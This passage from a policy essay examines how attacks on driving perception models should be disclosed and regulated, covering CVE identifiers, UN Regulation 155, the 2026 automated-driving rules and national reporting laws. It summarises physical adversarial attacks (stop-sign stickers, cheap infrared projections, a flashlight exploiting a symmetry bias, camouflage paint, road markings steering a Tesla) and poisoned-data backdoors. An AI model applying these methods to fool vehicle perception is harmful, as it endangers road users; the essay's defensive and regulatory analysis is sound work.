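A trained model is a better candidate because it has a version and somebody released it. Spring and colleagues imagined an identifier, "CVE-tee", for two public object detectors that fail to detect a person wearing a T-shirt with a certain pattern. They expected identifiers for models to add no more than several hundred entries a year to a catalogue that grew by about 20,000 in 2019, so volume is a weak objection. But they accepted that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. Each new model would therefore have open entries from the day of its release, and researchers who thought an entry would hurt their reputation might stop sharing their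 models.

A weakness in a model may already have been reported like a software bug. CVE-2019-8760 identifies a flaw in Face ID, the iPhone's face recognition, which Apple said it fixed by improving the Face ID machine learning models. Apple has released no details, so the flaw may not have been an adversarial example. Still, the case shows that a company can treat a model's behaviour as a flaw, replace the model and record the flaw under a normal identifier. A carmaker could do the same with a sign detector, and the 2020 rules even required issuers to accept a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one.

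Without the owner's cooperation, the outcome is less predictable. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, compare flaws in two security products. After researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a note, but nobody assigned a CVE identifier. A weakness that let outsiders build a copy of the model in a Proofpoint product did receive one, although an attacker would have needed many examples and their scores to exploit it.

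### The promise that a missed sign breaks

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions that allows somebody to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. For a car door, the policy is that only the owner and people the owner trusts may unlock it. A policy for a sign detector is harder to state, because everyone expects the detector to make some mistakes. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as the policy. An attacker who pushed the detector's errors above that rate would then have violated it.

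But an average rate would not reveal the attacks that matter most. Suppose a carmaker promises that its cars will miss no more than 10 stop signs in every 10,000, and they normally miss 5. An attacker then alters one sign in every 10,000 so that no car detects it. If cars pass each sign equally often, the average rises to about 6, which is still within the promise, even though every car misses the altered sign. To be useful as a security policy, the promise would have to cover the worst sign as well as the average.

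Cattell and colleagues want makers to write such promises down. They would replace the general definition of a vulnerability with a "flaw", meaning unexpected behaviour outside a particular model's stated intent and scope. Each maker would publish an extended model card, a document describing what the model is for, how well it performs, its limits, and any known problems the maker can't or won't resolve within about a year.

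Someone who finds a flaw would submit sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The maker would check that the samples produce those outputs, then decide whether they contradict the card. If the maker rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel that could examine the maker's confidential data. This would help in the car industry, where companies guard their test results. After accepting a report, the maker would keep the samples and run them automatically against later versions, because retraining can bring back an old mistake.

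Suppose a carmaker states in its model card that the car recognises standard stop signs in daylight from 50 metres. If stickers on such a sign stop the model from recognising it, that clearly contradicts the card, and the finder wouldn't have to prove that the weights are "vulnerable". But the carmaker could add that altered signs are out of scope. Cattell and colleagues do roughly this in one of their sample statements, which lists a type of adversarial example as a known vulnerability and tells people not to use the model for sensitive applications. A carmaker could hardly give that warning about a driving system, because driving is itself a sensitive application.

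The panel would have little power over an exclusion like this, since its job is to apply the card that the maker wrote. The proposal allows the scope to grow when many customers use a general-purpose model in a way its maker didn't foresee, but sticking things on road signs isn't a use of the model. The main advantage of a written exclusion is that buyers and regulators can read it and object, whereas at present a carmaker can decide it isn't responsible for stickers without telling anyone.

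The proposal would also need adjusting for security reports. Cattell and colleagues are rightly worried about biased samples, because a critic can make any model look bad by collecting only its mistakes. The maker could reject a security report for the same bias, but security testers always collect biased samples because they are looking for the worst input. In the paper's spam filter example, the maker learns almost nothing from one missed email, but an easy recipe for getting any email past the filter is valuable. Similarly, for a car, the panel would have to judge whether the recipe works and ignore how rare such signs are in ordinary traffic.

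Cattell and colleagues would probably not put stickers near the top of the list anyway. They describe adversarial stickers as possible but hard to carry out, and note that attackers tend to prefer easier methods. Wang and colleagues' many failed attempts to fool real cars support this view.

### Taking one set of stickers through the process

Spring and colleagues examined the steps in handling a flaw, from discovery to response. A case in which stickers kept one car from detecting a stop sign can show which of those steps need changing for driving models.

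Discovery needs the least change. Many academic researchers already look for these weaknesses, and by 2020 one list contained more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014. But the finder now has to show more than a single failure. The stickers hid the sign in all three runs. If the car normally missed one clean stop sign in a hundred, and the runs were independent, three misses in a row would occur by chance once in a million. So the stickers almost certainly had an effect. But three runs are too few to establish how reliable they are, because stickers that work only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three about 5% of the time.

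At intake, an analyst has to decide how urgent the report is. Most organisations rely partly on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 using eight answers about how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much damage would follow. When Spring and colleagues scored the gradient descent note, it got the maximum, 10.0. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, which includes a car crash for an algorithm that people use everywhere. Spring and colleagues suspected that the scoring system was unsuitable and that the note was not among the worst flaws ever recorded.

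Scoring the attack on a single car is only slightly easier. CVSS offers four options for where the attacker has to be, and none quite fits a person who touches the sign but never the car. Suppose the analyst chooses "physical" and rates the attack as highly complex. If the stickers only remove a symbol from the driver's display, which is a small loss of integrity, the formula gives 2.0. If the analyst assumes that the missing sign could affect the rest of the vehicle and cause a crash, the formula gives 6.8 for the same stickers and car. To choose between these scores, the analyst needs to know what the vehicle does with the detector's output, which an outside researcher usually can't find out.

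In analysis, the hard part is finding the cause, which Spring and colleagues considered an open research problem.

Sometimes a weakness in a driving model can be traced to its causes, though. In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models that draw a map of the road's edges from the car's cameras. The models tended to draw the two sides of a road as matching. At a fork, where one edge turns away and the other continues straight, a model would often draw two straight edges. Without any interference, one model drew 31 of 100 such scenes as symmetrical, and another drew 60. Lou and colleagues traced this partly to the training data, in which only about a fifth of scenes were asymmetrical, and partly to how the models link the two edges and represent them. This would be a good diagnosis for ordinary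 software, but unlike with a faulty line of code, correcting one cause leaves the others in place.

Coordination requires knowing whom to tell. The maker of the affected car is easy to identify, but the detector may come from a supplier that also sells it to other brands. No public list shows which cars contain which models. The software industry has found it difficult to create such lists, known as software bills of materials, even for ordinary components. Spring and colleagues expect some makers to refuse to disclose their models, claiming that their choice of algorithm is a trade secret. A body such as Auto-ISAC could partly get around this by warning all its members, who could then check their own suppliers in private.

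Security researchers usually warn the maker before publishing a flaw, while machine learning researchers usually publish without warning, which Spring and colleagues call "zero notification". This is partly because academics need to publish quickly, but the practice also has some logic. Delay is useful when the maker can use the time to repair something, but if a weakness affects every model and nobody knows how to remove it, waiting does not make publication any safer.

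That argument is much weaker for stickers known to work on a particular car. The maker could add the stickers to its training data or start checking the detector against a map, but both take time. Researchers who study models have delayed publication before. Cattell and colleagues recount that when a team from Google found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce its training data, it told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

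The response to a software flaw normally begins with a version number. A company's scanner finds that a web server runs Apache 2.2.31, looks up the known flaws in that version and prompts staff to update it. No scanner can determine that certain stickers will fool a detector. Spring and colleagues feared that people might learn exactly which systems were vulnerable but be unable to do anything about it. Carmakers are better placed than most companies to identify vulnerable systems, at least in connected cars, because they can record which software each car runs without needing customers to scan anything.

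A weakness can also be addressed without changing the model. For the T-shirt, Spring and colleagues suggest adding infrared cameras, since a shirt with a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one, or enforcing a dress code where the cameras are in use. For the stop sign, the equivalent might be sending a road crew to remove the stickers or marking the sign on the car's map. These measures reduce the danger from known stickers, but they make it difficult to declare a report closed. A researcher who repeats the test six months later may unknowingly be testing a newer model. If the stickers no longer work, the reason could be a deliberate fix or a side effect of retraining.

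### Backdoors that somebody planted and weaknesses that nobody did

NVIDIA allows one exception to its rule. If somebody poisons the training data to put a backdoor in the model, the resulting weight file may deserve its own identifier. Lou and colleagues cite earlier attacks of this kind on lane detection, in which an everyday object such as a traffic cone caused the poisoned model to misdetect the lanes. The fault is in one file, and users can stop using it once they are notified. Even so, NVIDIA thinks companies would often do better to check where their models come from.

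A sticker attack is easy to demonstrate and hard to repair. Repairing a backdoored model may only require going back to a clean file, but somebody has to suspect the model first. A notice about the backdoor also may not reach developers who have trained the model further, and their version is a different file that may still contain the backdoor. Spring and colleagues ran into this problem with the detectors in their T-shirt example. One detector, Faster R-CNN, had appeared in several programming languages and frameworks, and they judged that tracking all the trained versions and their descendants would be a substantial task.

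The word "deliberately" is the weakest part of the exception. The models biased towards symmetrical roads work well on most roads but fail in certain places, and an attacker can cause the failure on purpose. In real-world tests, Lou and colleagues placed a bright flashlight beside the road at eight asymmetrical locations, and the model drew a straight road at all eight. Without the flashlight, it had made this mistake at only one of them. If a car misses a turning, the result for the passenger is the same whether or not somebody intended the weakness. An outsider who discovers such behaviour generally can't tell from the weights whether it was deliberate.

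As NVIDIA could argue, the accidental bias is in general a type of weakness and not a defect in one file, because it also appears in models from other developers. It would suit an entry in the catalogue of weakness types. But a car sold with one of these models is still a specific product that draws certain junctions wrongly. It seems better to ask whether somebody can reproduce the failure in that product and whether its maker can do anything about it than whether anybody intended it.

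### What researchers did with their findings

Researchers do report attacks on driving models to companies, although some of their papers include very little about the result. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) used infrared light, which people can't see but many car cameras can detect. They printed a pattern on transparent film and projected it onto road signs with an infrared lamp, using equipment that cost less than $50. When a camera filmed the signs from a car passing at 30 km/h, the models misread or missed them in 84% to 98% of frames, depending on the sign and the intended mistake. In one test, a model misread a 100 km/h limit as 30 km/h.

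Zimmer and colleagues sent their findings and a method for detecting the attack to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi. They chose companies whose systems resemble the one they had assumed, with cameras that lack an infrared filter. It is hard to say who is responsible for such a weakness, because Sony and OnSemi make image sensors, Mobileye supplies driver assistance to carmakers, and Mercedes and Tesla sell the cars. An infrared filter would block the attack completely but make the camera worse at night, so a sensor maker can't simply add one for every customer. The paper's ethics section lists the five companies but doesn't mention any reply or product change.

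Lou and colleagues gave details of the symmetry problem and possible countermeasures to the maintainers of the affected models and to "the relevant companies". They don't name the companies, and their disclosure statement mentions no replies. The maintainers were the right people to tell, because the attack had succeeded against their models and they could release better ones. The companies had to work out for themselves whether their products behaved in the same way.

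Wang and colleagues had the strongest evidence, because they tested cars that people can buy, and they told the affected car's maker about the effect of their stickers. They highlight five of the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States and say that the four cars came from four of those five, but they don't say which four, to preserve anonymity. This makes it harder for an attacker to choose a target, but it also means owners can't find out whether their car is affected, as with the two automakers that Shah and Curry left unnamed.

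Other researchers publish an attack without mentioning whether they reported it. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a paint pattern that makes a car hard for other cars to detect. They covered a full-size Audi with it and photographed it with six cameras arranged like those on an automated vehicle. On three models not used to design the pattern, an average of 51% of the detections that succeeded with normal paint failed with the pattern. The code is public. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that the method could be misused and argue that developers can use it to test and strengthen their systems, but they don't mention contacting a company.

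| Study | What the researchers attacked | Whom they told | Companies named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer and colleagues | Open models, with separate cameras | Two carmakers, a driver-assistance supplier and two sensor makers | Yes |
| Lou and colleagues | Open models, including one on a test vehicle | Model maintainers and "relevant companies" | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Four cars on sale | Maker of the affected car | No |
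| Lyu and colleagues | Open models, with a camouflaged car | No report mentioned | None to name |

Zimmer and colleagues name the companies they notified, but they did not test any company's own sign-recognition system. They used cameras with Sony and OnSemi sensors, but the models that misread the signs were open ones. Their list therefore shows only that they thought Teslas and Mercedes might misread signs under infrared light. The study that did find a failure in a commercial car doesn't identify the car. Each decision is understandable, but together they give the public almost no information about which cars have a problem.

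The lack of recorded replies is also hard to interpret. Researchers often finish a paper soon after they send their reports, and the paper would not show whether a company answered later, asked them to keep its answer private, or tested its cars and found that they resist the attack. A CVE identifier, or an accepted report in the scheme that Cattell and colleagues propose, would at least leave a public record that somebody could update.

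The response probably also depends on what the researchers attacked. The maker of the car that missed the stop sign received evidence of a failure in its own product that its staff could reproduce. Mercedes and Tesla received evidence that other people's models fail, and reason to think theirs might too. An intake analyst could reasonably file that as general threat information without opening a case. The infrared lamp is cheap enough that a carmaker could check within days, but no coordinated disclosure rule requires a company to test its own product because someone else's failed.

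A report of the camouflage attack has no obvious recipient. The pattern was on an Audi, but the flaw was in the models that failed to detect the car, so Audi had nothing to repair in it. Lyu and colleagues could have written to the maintainers of the open models, or to every carmaker whose cars build a similar overhead view of the road from several cameras. The public code may be more useful to carmakers than a letter, since they can use it to test whether their own detectors would miss the car. An attacker can use it too, though the pattern has to cover most of a vehicle and would need to be optimised again for a different type of car.

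## The case for making security testing and reporting a legal duty

Supporters of regulation want the law to require carmakers to look for weaknesses before selling a vehicle, watch for attacks afterwards, and report what they find to a public authority. Coordinated disclosure, by contrast, relies on carmakers' cooperation.

The economic argument for a legal duty is that a carmaker bears only part of the harm from an attack. Suppose a repair costs $10 million and would prevent an expected $30 million of harm, of which the maker would pay $6 million in compensation and lost sales. The repair is worth making, but the maker would save $4 million by not making it, and passengers, other road users and insurers would bear most of the harm. Something like this calculation does happen inside companies. Jing, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Automotive Attack Surfaces*, interviewed 15 specialists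 in vehicle security, and Jing (2025), in *Towards Enhancing Security and Safety in Modern Vehicles*, gives a fuller account of the answers. Interviewees at carmakers said they constantly had to compromise with development teams, whose priority is features that sell cars. One said that developers often refused to fix bugs when the only evidence came from the company's own security testing. A legal requirement would give security staff an argument for repairs that doesn't depend on sales.

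Voluntary programmes are also uneven, because each carmaker decides how to treat the people who report flaws. A mediator such as ASRG can publish a flaw but can't make anyone repair it, whereas an authority that approves vehicles can stop a company from selling a model, even before the first customer drives one.

Some researchers think that pressure from security researchers matters more. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Security researchers are the main factor motivating automakers to invest* (2025), an interview with two specialists at the security company Kaspersky, makes this claim in its headline. Kaspersky does this kind of research, so it isn't neutral, though the Jeep recall gives the claim some support. But publicity usually comes after the cars are on the road, and only for the cars that researchers happen to choose.

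### From the company audit to the yearly report

The most important law of this kind is UN Regulation 155, which the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) introduced in 2021. By June 2023, 58 parties applied it, according to *UN R155* (2023), a page on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes the regulation's two tiers, in which an authority first certifies how a company manages security and then approves each type of vehicle. The current text is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025).

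A carmaker that wants to sell a new model with a phone app, wireless updates and cameras that read road signs must first obtain a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes and responsibilities through which it handles security. It has to show the authority how it identifies risks, tests vehicles, responds to attacks and manages its suppliers. These processes must cover development, production and the whole time any vehicle of that type remains in use. The certificate lasts for up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner. Guidelines from the Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport (2022) separate this company audit from the assessment of the vehicle, and each has its own report.

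The maker then carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the new model, covering its parts, how they interact, and outside systems such as the servers behind the app. The maker must consider every threat listed in the regulation's Annex 5 as well as "any other relevant risk". It must then protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies, in proportion to their seriousness.

Before approval, the manufacturer must test whether its protections work. The authority, or a laboratory acting for it, then checks the documents and tests a vehicle, sometimes together with the manufacturer. It tests only a sample of the protections, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated as high. The official test is meant to verify that the manufacturer has installed the protections it documented. This is narrower than red-teaming, because a tester can confirm that the app encrypts its messages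 as described without looking for a forgotten console that lets strangers into the server.

The authority must refuse approval if the maker skipped a threat in Annex 5, failed to protect the vehicle against a risk it had identified, tested too little or supplied too little information. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a carmaker might apply wherever the checks are easiest. To discourage this, each authority must show the others its methods and minimum standards before it grants its first approval, and they have 14 days to comment.

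After the car goes on sale, the maker must monitor it continually, using data from the vehicles. At least once a year it must report the results to the authority, including any new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. If they don't, the authority can order a remedy. It can also withdraw the company's certificate, and the affected models may then lose their approval. A separate rule, UN Regulation 156, covers how makers manage software updates.

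If these rules had applied to GM's 2010 flaw, the company would have had to explain it to an authority about four times before completing the repair. The authority could have objected after the first explanation. But the regulation requires makers to deal with serious vulnerabilities only "within a reasonable timeframe", with no set number of days, and GM could have argued that nobody in the industry knew how to repair the cars any faster.

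Outside researchers have no formal role under the regulation. The maker needs a process for detecting and responding to vulnerabilities, and a sensible process would include reading researchers' emails. However, the regulation doesn't require the maker to acknowledge a report, tell the researcher what happened or inform owners. It does let an authority ask questions that a journalist can't. If the two automakers that Shah and Curry left unnamed had made their cars for a country that applies the regulation, an official there could have asked whether anybody had used the flaw before the pair reported it.

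### The engineering standard behind the certificate

Regulation 155 describes what a maker must achieve but gives little guidance on how to do it. Most companies get that guidance from ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary engineering standard published in 2021. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle-security company VicOne, describes the standard as widely used to meet the regulation. The regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know about, so a maker may comply in some other way.

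The standard centres on threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the things worth protecting, such as the computer that controls the door locks. They work out how an attacker could reach each one, perhaps from the phone app through the car's wireless unit. Then they estimate how serious and how likely each attack is, and decide what to do about it.

Jing's interviewees found these analyses difficult. One reported that the first step, listing what needs protection, often takes more than half the total time because suppliers haven't provided enough information. Finding the attack routes still depends on the analyst's experience. All 11 interviewees who carried out the analyses complained that they lacked objective criteria, and one said that his company and its supplier could analyse the same product and reach very different results.

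That inconsistency also affects the official tests. Because the authority concentrates on risks that the maker rated as high, it is less likely to check the protection against a risk that an engineer underestimated. It can also test protections against lower-rated risks, but its staff would need to suspect that the rating was wrong.

### Lasers, stickers and Annex 5

The threat list in Annex 5 covers software intrusion best. It includes unauthorised access to a company's servers, malicious apps, corrupted updates, and developer passwords left in a finished product. The flaws that Shah and Curry found would fit the list easily, but attacks on sensors and models are harder to place.

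| Attack | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Protection listed for it |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite-navigation signals | Spoofed messages, with satellite navigation as an example | Check that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| Laser pulses aimed at a lidar | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Changing what a sensor measures | Manipulated sensor information, such as a magnet near a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
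| Backdoor in a supplied model | Hardware or software engineered to enable an attack | Good practice in development |
| Stickers on a stop sign | None | None |

Sensor spoofing is therefore covered, but the protections don't suit every form of it. A lidar can't authenticate a laser pulse the way a car can authenticate a digitally signed message, and an attacker beside the road has no access to revoke. The most useful advice is in a different part of the annex, on falsified vehicle data, where UNECE suggests comparing data from several sources, which is similar to sensor fusion.

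Annex 5 never mentions machine learning or adversarial examples, so it leaves out attacks like the one in another experiment in Jing's thesis. He placed small markings on a road and made Tesla's Autopilot detect a lane that wasn't there, although no intruder had entered the car and no sensor was faulty. A marking only one centimetre wide was enough, and in one test the car steered towards oncoming traffic.

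The regulation seems to cover attacks that use paint on a road, since its definitions don't require an attacker to touch the car. It defines a vulnerability as any weakness of an asset that a threat can exploit, and makers must consider all relevant risks, listed or not. A carmaker could still argue that these attacks fall outside the regulation, because it defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" and paint doesn't threaten a component. The list therefore still matters. If a maker skips a listed threat, the authority has a clear reason to refuse approval, but if the threat is unlisted, the authority's staff must first think of the attack and then win the argument that it is covered.

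Opponents of mandates often say that rules lag behind attacks, and the annex seems to be an example. Difficulty passing amendments is not the only reason. In June 2023, all 35 UNECE parties present voted for clearer explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The spoofing examples in the current text are still messages from other vehicles, roadside equipment and satellites. A later supplement took effect in January 2025, and a Council of the European Union list of UN vehicle regulations due for possible amendment in June 2026 did not include Regulation 155. Adversarial examples were not new by then. Members could probably add an entry for them, but it would be difficult to agree on the protection to list beside it.

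### The automated-driving rules of June 2026

Regulation 155 applies to ordinary cars as well as robotaxis. On 24 June 2026, the same UN forum adopted the first international rules specifically for systems that drive without a human, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of two legal texts with different effects, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as a single framework.

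One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 international agreement that includes the United States. It doesn't bind carmakers directly. Each member country is expected to begin a process for bringing some or all of the text into its own law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A country that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

The other is a UN Regulation under the same 1958 agreement as Regulation 155. Authorities in countries that apply the regulation would approve automated vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. After the forum adopted the text, provisionally numbered 185, a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave members of the agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027.

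The two texts grew out of the same work and take a similar approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer needs a safety management system and must test its vehicles in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It then presents a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley points out that the draft sets no single pass mark. This suits a robotaxi, which meets far more situations than any fixed test could include, but leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case.

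NHTSA's summary of the draft technical regulation lists general requirements for driving, interaction with users, the safety management system, the testing environment, the safety case and monitoring after deployment, but not for cyber security. The omission may do little harm in countries that apply Regulation 155, because a robotaxi there would also need cyber security approval under that regulation. A country that adopted only the technical regulation would have to deal with intrusion through some other law.

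A safety case could still cover deception. If a manufacturer claims that its vehicle stops at stop signs, an assessor could ask what happens when somebody has put stickers on a sign. Whether assessors will ask depends partly on a guidance document that is meant to explain what evidence manufacturers should provide. The document was still in draft in spring 2026. The working party was due to receive a revised version in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

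The rules on monitoring may be more useful for security than the approval itself. Under the January draft, manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities, and vehicles must record safety data about their driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. If a robotaxi braked hard for a ghost car created with a laser and another vehicle hit it from behind, the manufacturer would presumably have to report the crash. The recorded data could then help investigators find out whether an attacker or an ordinary malfunction caused it. But if a researcher produced the same ghost car on a closed track, the manufacturer might have nothing to report, because nothing had happened in traffic. That would be unfortunate, since the harmless demonstration reveals the same weakness.

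Countries that import automated vehicles may also depend heavily on the country that approves them. During the drafting, a Swiss representative asked whether one paragraph on authorities' powers also applied to countries that receive vehicles approved elsewhere. The British representative said it applied only to the authority that granted the approval. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the new rules but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

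### Who must be told, and how soon

Regulation 155 has covered all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024, but in Great Britain it has covered only new vehicle types since June 2026, according to VicOne. A British buyer can therefore still buy a new car of an older type that never went through the process.

The United States has no equivalent approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA's guidance on cyber security is voluntary. Recall law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of a safety defect within five working days, but that period starts only when the company decides that the flaw affects safety.

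China requires both approval and rapid reporting. Its mandatory standard on vehicle cyber security, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. China's representative at the UN said that its national regulation on automated driving would build on the global technical regulation and add more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Separate rules from 2021 require suppliers of network products to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The same rules generally stop researchers from publishing a flaw before the supplier has a fix, and from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the supplier. A researcher in China could therefore report a flaw to a foreign carmaker but not ask a foreign mediator for help.

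| Place | Security approval before sale | Who must hear about a flaw, and when | Place of outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Regulation 155, all new vehicles | Approval authority, at least once a year | No formal role |
| Great Britain | Regulation 155, new types only | Approval authority, at least once a year | No formal role |
| United States | None | NHTSA, within five working days of the maker finding a safety defect | Voluntary company programmes |
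| China | National standard, new types | Industry ministry, within two days | May report, but generally may not publish before a fix |

Two newer European laws that could fill the gaps in Regulation 155 largely exclude type-approved cars. The AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks, and its article on robustness names poisoned training data and adversarial examples, such as the stickers. These requirements don't apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The European Commission only has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Regulation 155 does bind carmakers, but it doesn't mention the sticker problem.

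The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets security requirements for products with digital parts but excludes vehicles covered by the EU's general vehicle-safety regulation. It may still cover equipment added later. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) examines the boundary between the act and the automotive standard, and cites the research on dealer-fitted Bluetooth alarms. If a company sold such an alarm in Europe as a separate product, the act could apply to the alarm but not to the car.

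The act also sets much shorter reporting deadlines than Regulation 155. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must also have a policy for coordinated disclosure, so that outside researchers have somewhere to report flaws. A carmaker covered only by Regulation 155 has neither duty, although a flaw in a car can do more damage than one in most other connected products.

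Requiring every company to report flaws before repairing them is risky, because the authority gradually collects instructions for attacking many products that are still vulnerable. Anyone who breaks into its records, or works there and misuses them, gets the whole collection. A yearly report is less risky because the maker will already have repaired many of the flaws in it, but for the same reason it's of little use for warning other companies. Europe's 24-hour rule is a reasonable compromise because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using, which are no longer fully secret. China's rule also covers flaws that attackers aren't yet using, so the government can learn of a researcher's private discovery long before any car is patched.

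Regulation 155 creates a smaller collection of a different kind by requiring authorities to upload each approval and its supporting documents to a shared UN database within 14 days. The database is meant to let countries check each other's work, but an intruder could also use it to learn which risks a carmaker had found and how it had dealt with them, if the documents contain enough detail.

### Whether certificates improve security

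The interviews offer the most detailed evidence on how companies respond to these rules. Between November 2022 and March 2023, the researchers interviewed 15 people at nine companies, including carmakers and suppliers, who had on average about six years of experience in security. The team recorded the interviews, and two researchers separately sorted the answers into themes and then resolved their differences.

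The interviewees gave the threat descriptions in Regulation 155 an average rating of 2.77 on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave a comparable Chinese standard 2.72. The scores were especially low for advice on how to test for each threat. Fourteen of the 15 interviewees thought the regulation largely copied its threats from other kinds of computing and neglected those common in cars. The researchers used the interviews to build their own list, which grew from 38 threats to 119.

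The most damaging finding from the interviews is that carmakers treated the rules as a test to pass with as little effort as possible. This supports the objection that certificates reward paperwork. But the interviewee who described this most bluntly also said that his company had already considered every threat in the regulation and didn't rely on the regulation for security. A company like that loses little by treating the certificate as a formality. The risk comes from weaker companies that do the same, and interviews with 15 volunteers can't show how many there are.

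Several interviewees wanted stricter rules. Carmakers didn't know how much protection was enough. One asked whether a company that lets customers open doors with a digital key must keep attackers out of the wireless connection altogether, or only prevent them from doing damage once inside. Another complained that neither manufacturers nor certifiers knew how to carry out the security test, and a third that certifiers could interpret vague requirements as they liked. Measurable criteria would help with all of this, but they would also make it easier for companies to prepare only for the test. For example, if a rule required cars to recognise signs bearing ten particular sticker designs, companies would train on those ten.

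The researchers finished the interviews more than a year before Regulation 155 covered all new vehicles in the EU, so they recorded how companies prepared for the rules but not what happened to their cars afterwards. A comparison of flaws in similar vehicles before and after approval became compulsory would be much better evidence, but nobody appears to have made one.

Attacks on individual cars don't settle the matter either. After the interviews, Jing and colleagues wrote a program that searches for routes through a vehicle's internal network, and used the results to attack five real cars. They reached the controls of one through the company's server, another through a malicious app, and three through the web browser on the central screen. Annex 5 lists the first two methods of entry, so a maker following the regulation should have considered them. But it isn't clear whether these cars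 had approval, so the attacks can't be counted as failures of the approval system. The Australian case is more suggestive. Shah claimed that he could unlock one company's cars in most of the world. If that included Europe, the company probably held a certificate for its security processes while its administrator credentials were in code that outsiders could read. One such failure doesn't make the certificate worthless, but an auditor who reads descriptions of processes could easily miss it.

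One specialist interviewed also wanted regulators to provide a secure way for companies to share information about threats. Published accounts often leave out the details other companies need to test their own cars, and strict internal checks stop companies from passing those details on. Auto-ISAC already lets its members exchange such information, but they choose what to share. A compulsory system would include companies that now share nothing, but it would also create the central store of unrepaired flaws that makes mandatory reporting risky.

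## Whether attacks on driving AI are outpacing defences

A legal duty to protect vehicles assumes that protection is possible. New attacks on driving AI appear so often that they seem to be outpacing the defences, which casts doubt on that assumption. Whether they are depends on the measure used. Researchers are certainly publishing more attacks each year. There is some evidence that attacks succeed more often against the models researchers use, but very little that they succeed more often against vehicles on sale.

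In 2022 Shen and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on the security of AI in automated driving, and a later review by Zhang and colleagues selected 121. These counts aren't reliable evidence of rapid growth, because Zhang and colleagues concentrated on sensor attacks and included drones and small ground robots as well as cars. They sort the attacks into 34 types, many of which work only under certain conditions. Some require a car that relies only on cameras, and others require one that gives lidar more weight than its other sensors. A car that doesn't meet the condition may be safe from the attack, however many papers describe it.

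Success against a research model is better evidence, but few researchers go on to test their attacks on a real car. Wang and colleagues found six projects from 2017 to 2024 that had fooled sign detectors with physical stickers or posters. Only two also tested a commercial vehicle. Those two each used a single model of car, which one team didn't identify, and tried each attack once.

### Thirty tests on four cars

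The best evidence about vehicles on sale is the rooftop experiment in which stickers hid a stop sign from one of four cars. Wang and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks, known as RP2, SIB and FTE, because each had already fooled models it wasn't designed on. The inventors had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. Two of the copies worked about as well against the original models as the inventors had reported, and the third worked better, so poor copying probably doesn't explain the later failures.

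The researchers designed each attack against two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six sticker designs for each kind of sign. Of the four cars, one recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. That made five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design. The cars recognised the clean signs in every run.

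| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | Stop-sign stickers designed against Faster R-CNN |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | Stop-sign stickers designed against YOLO v5 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | Nothing |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) | |

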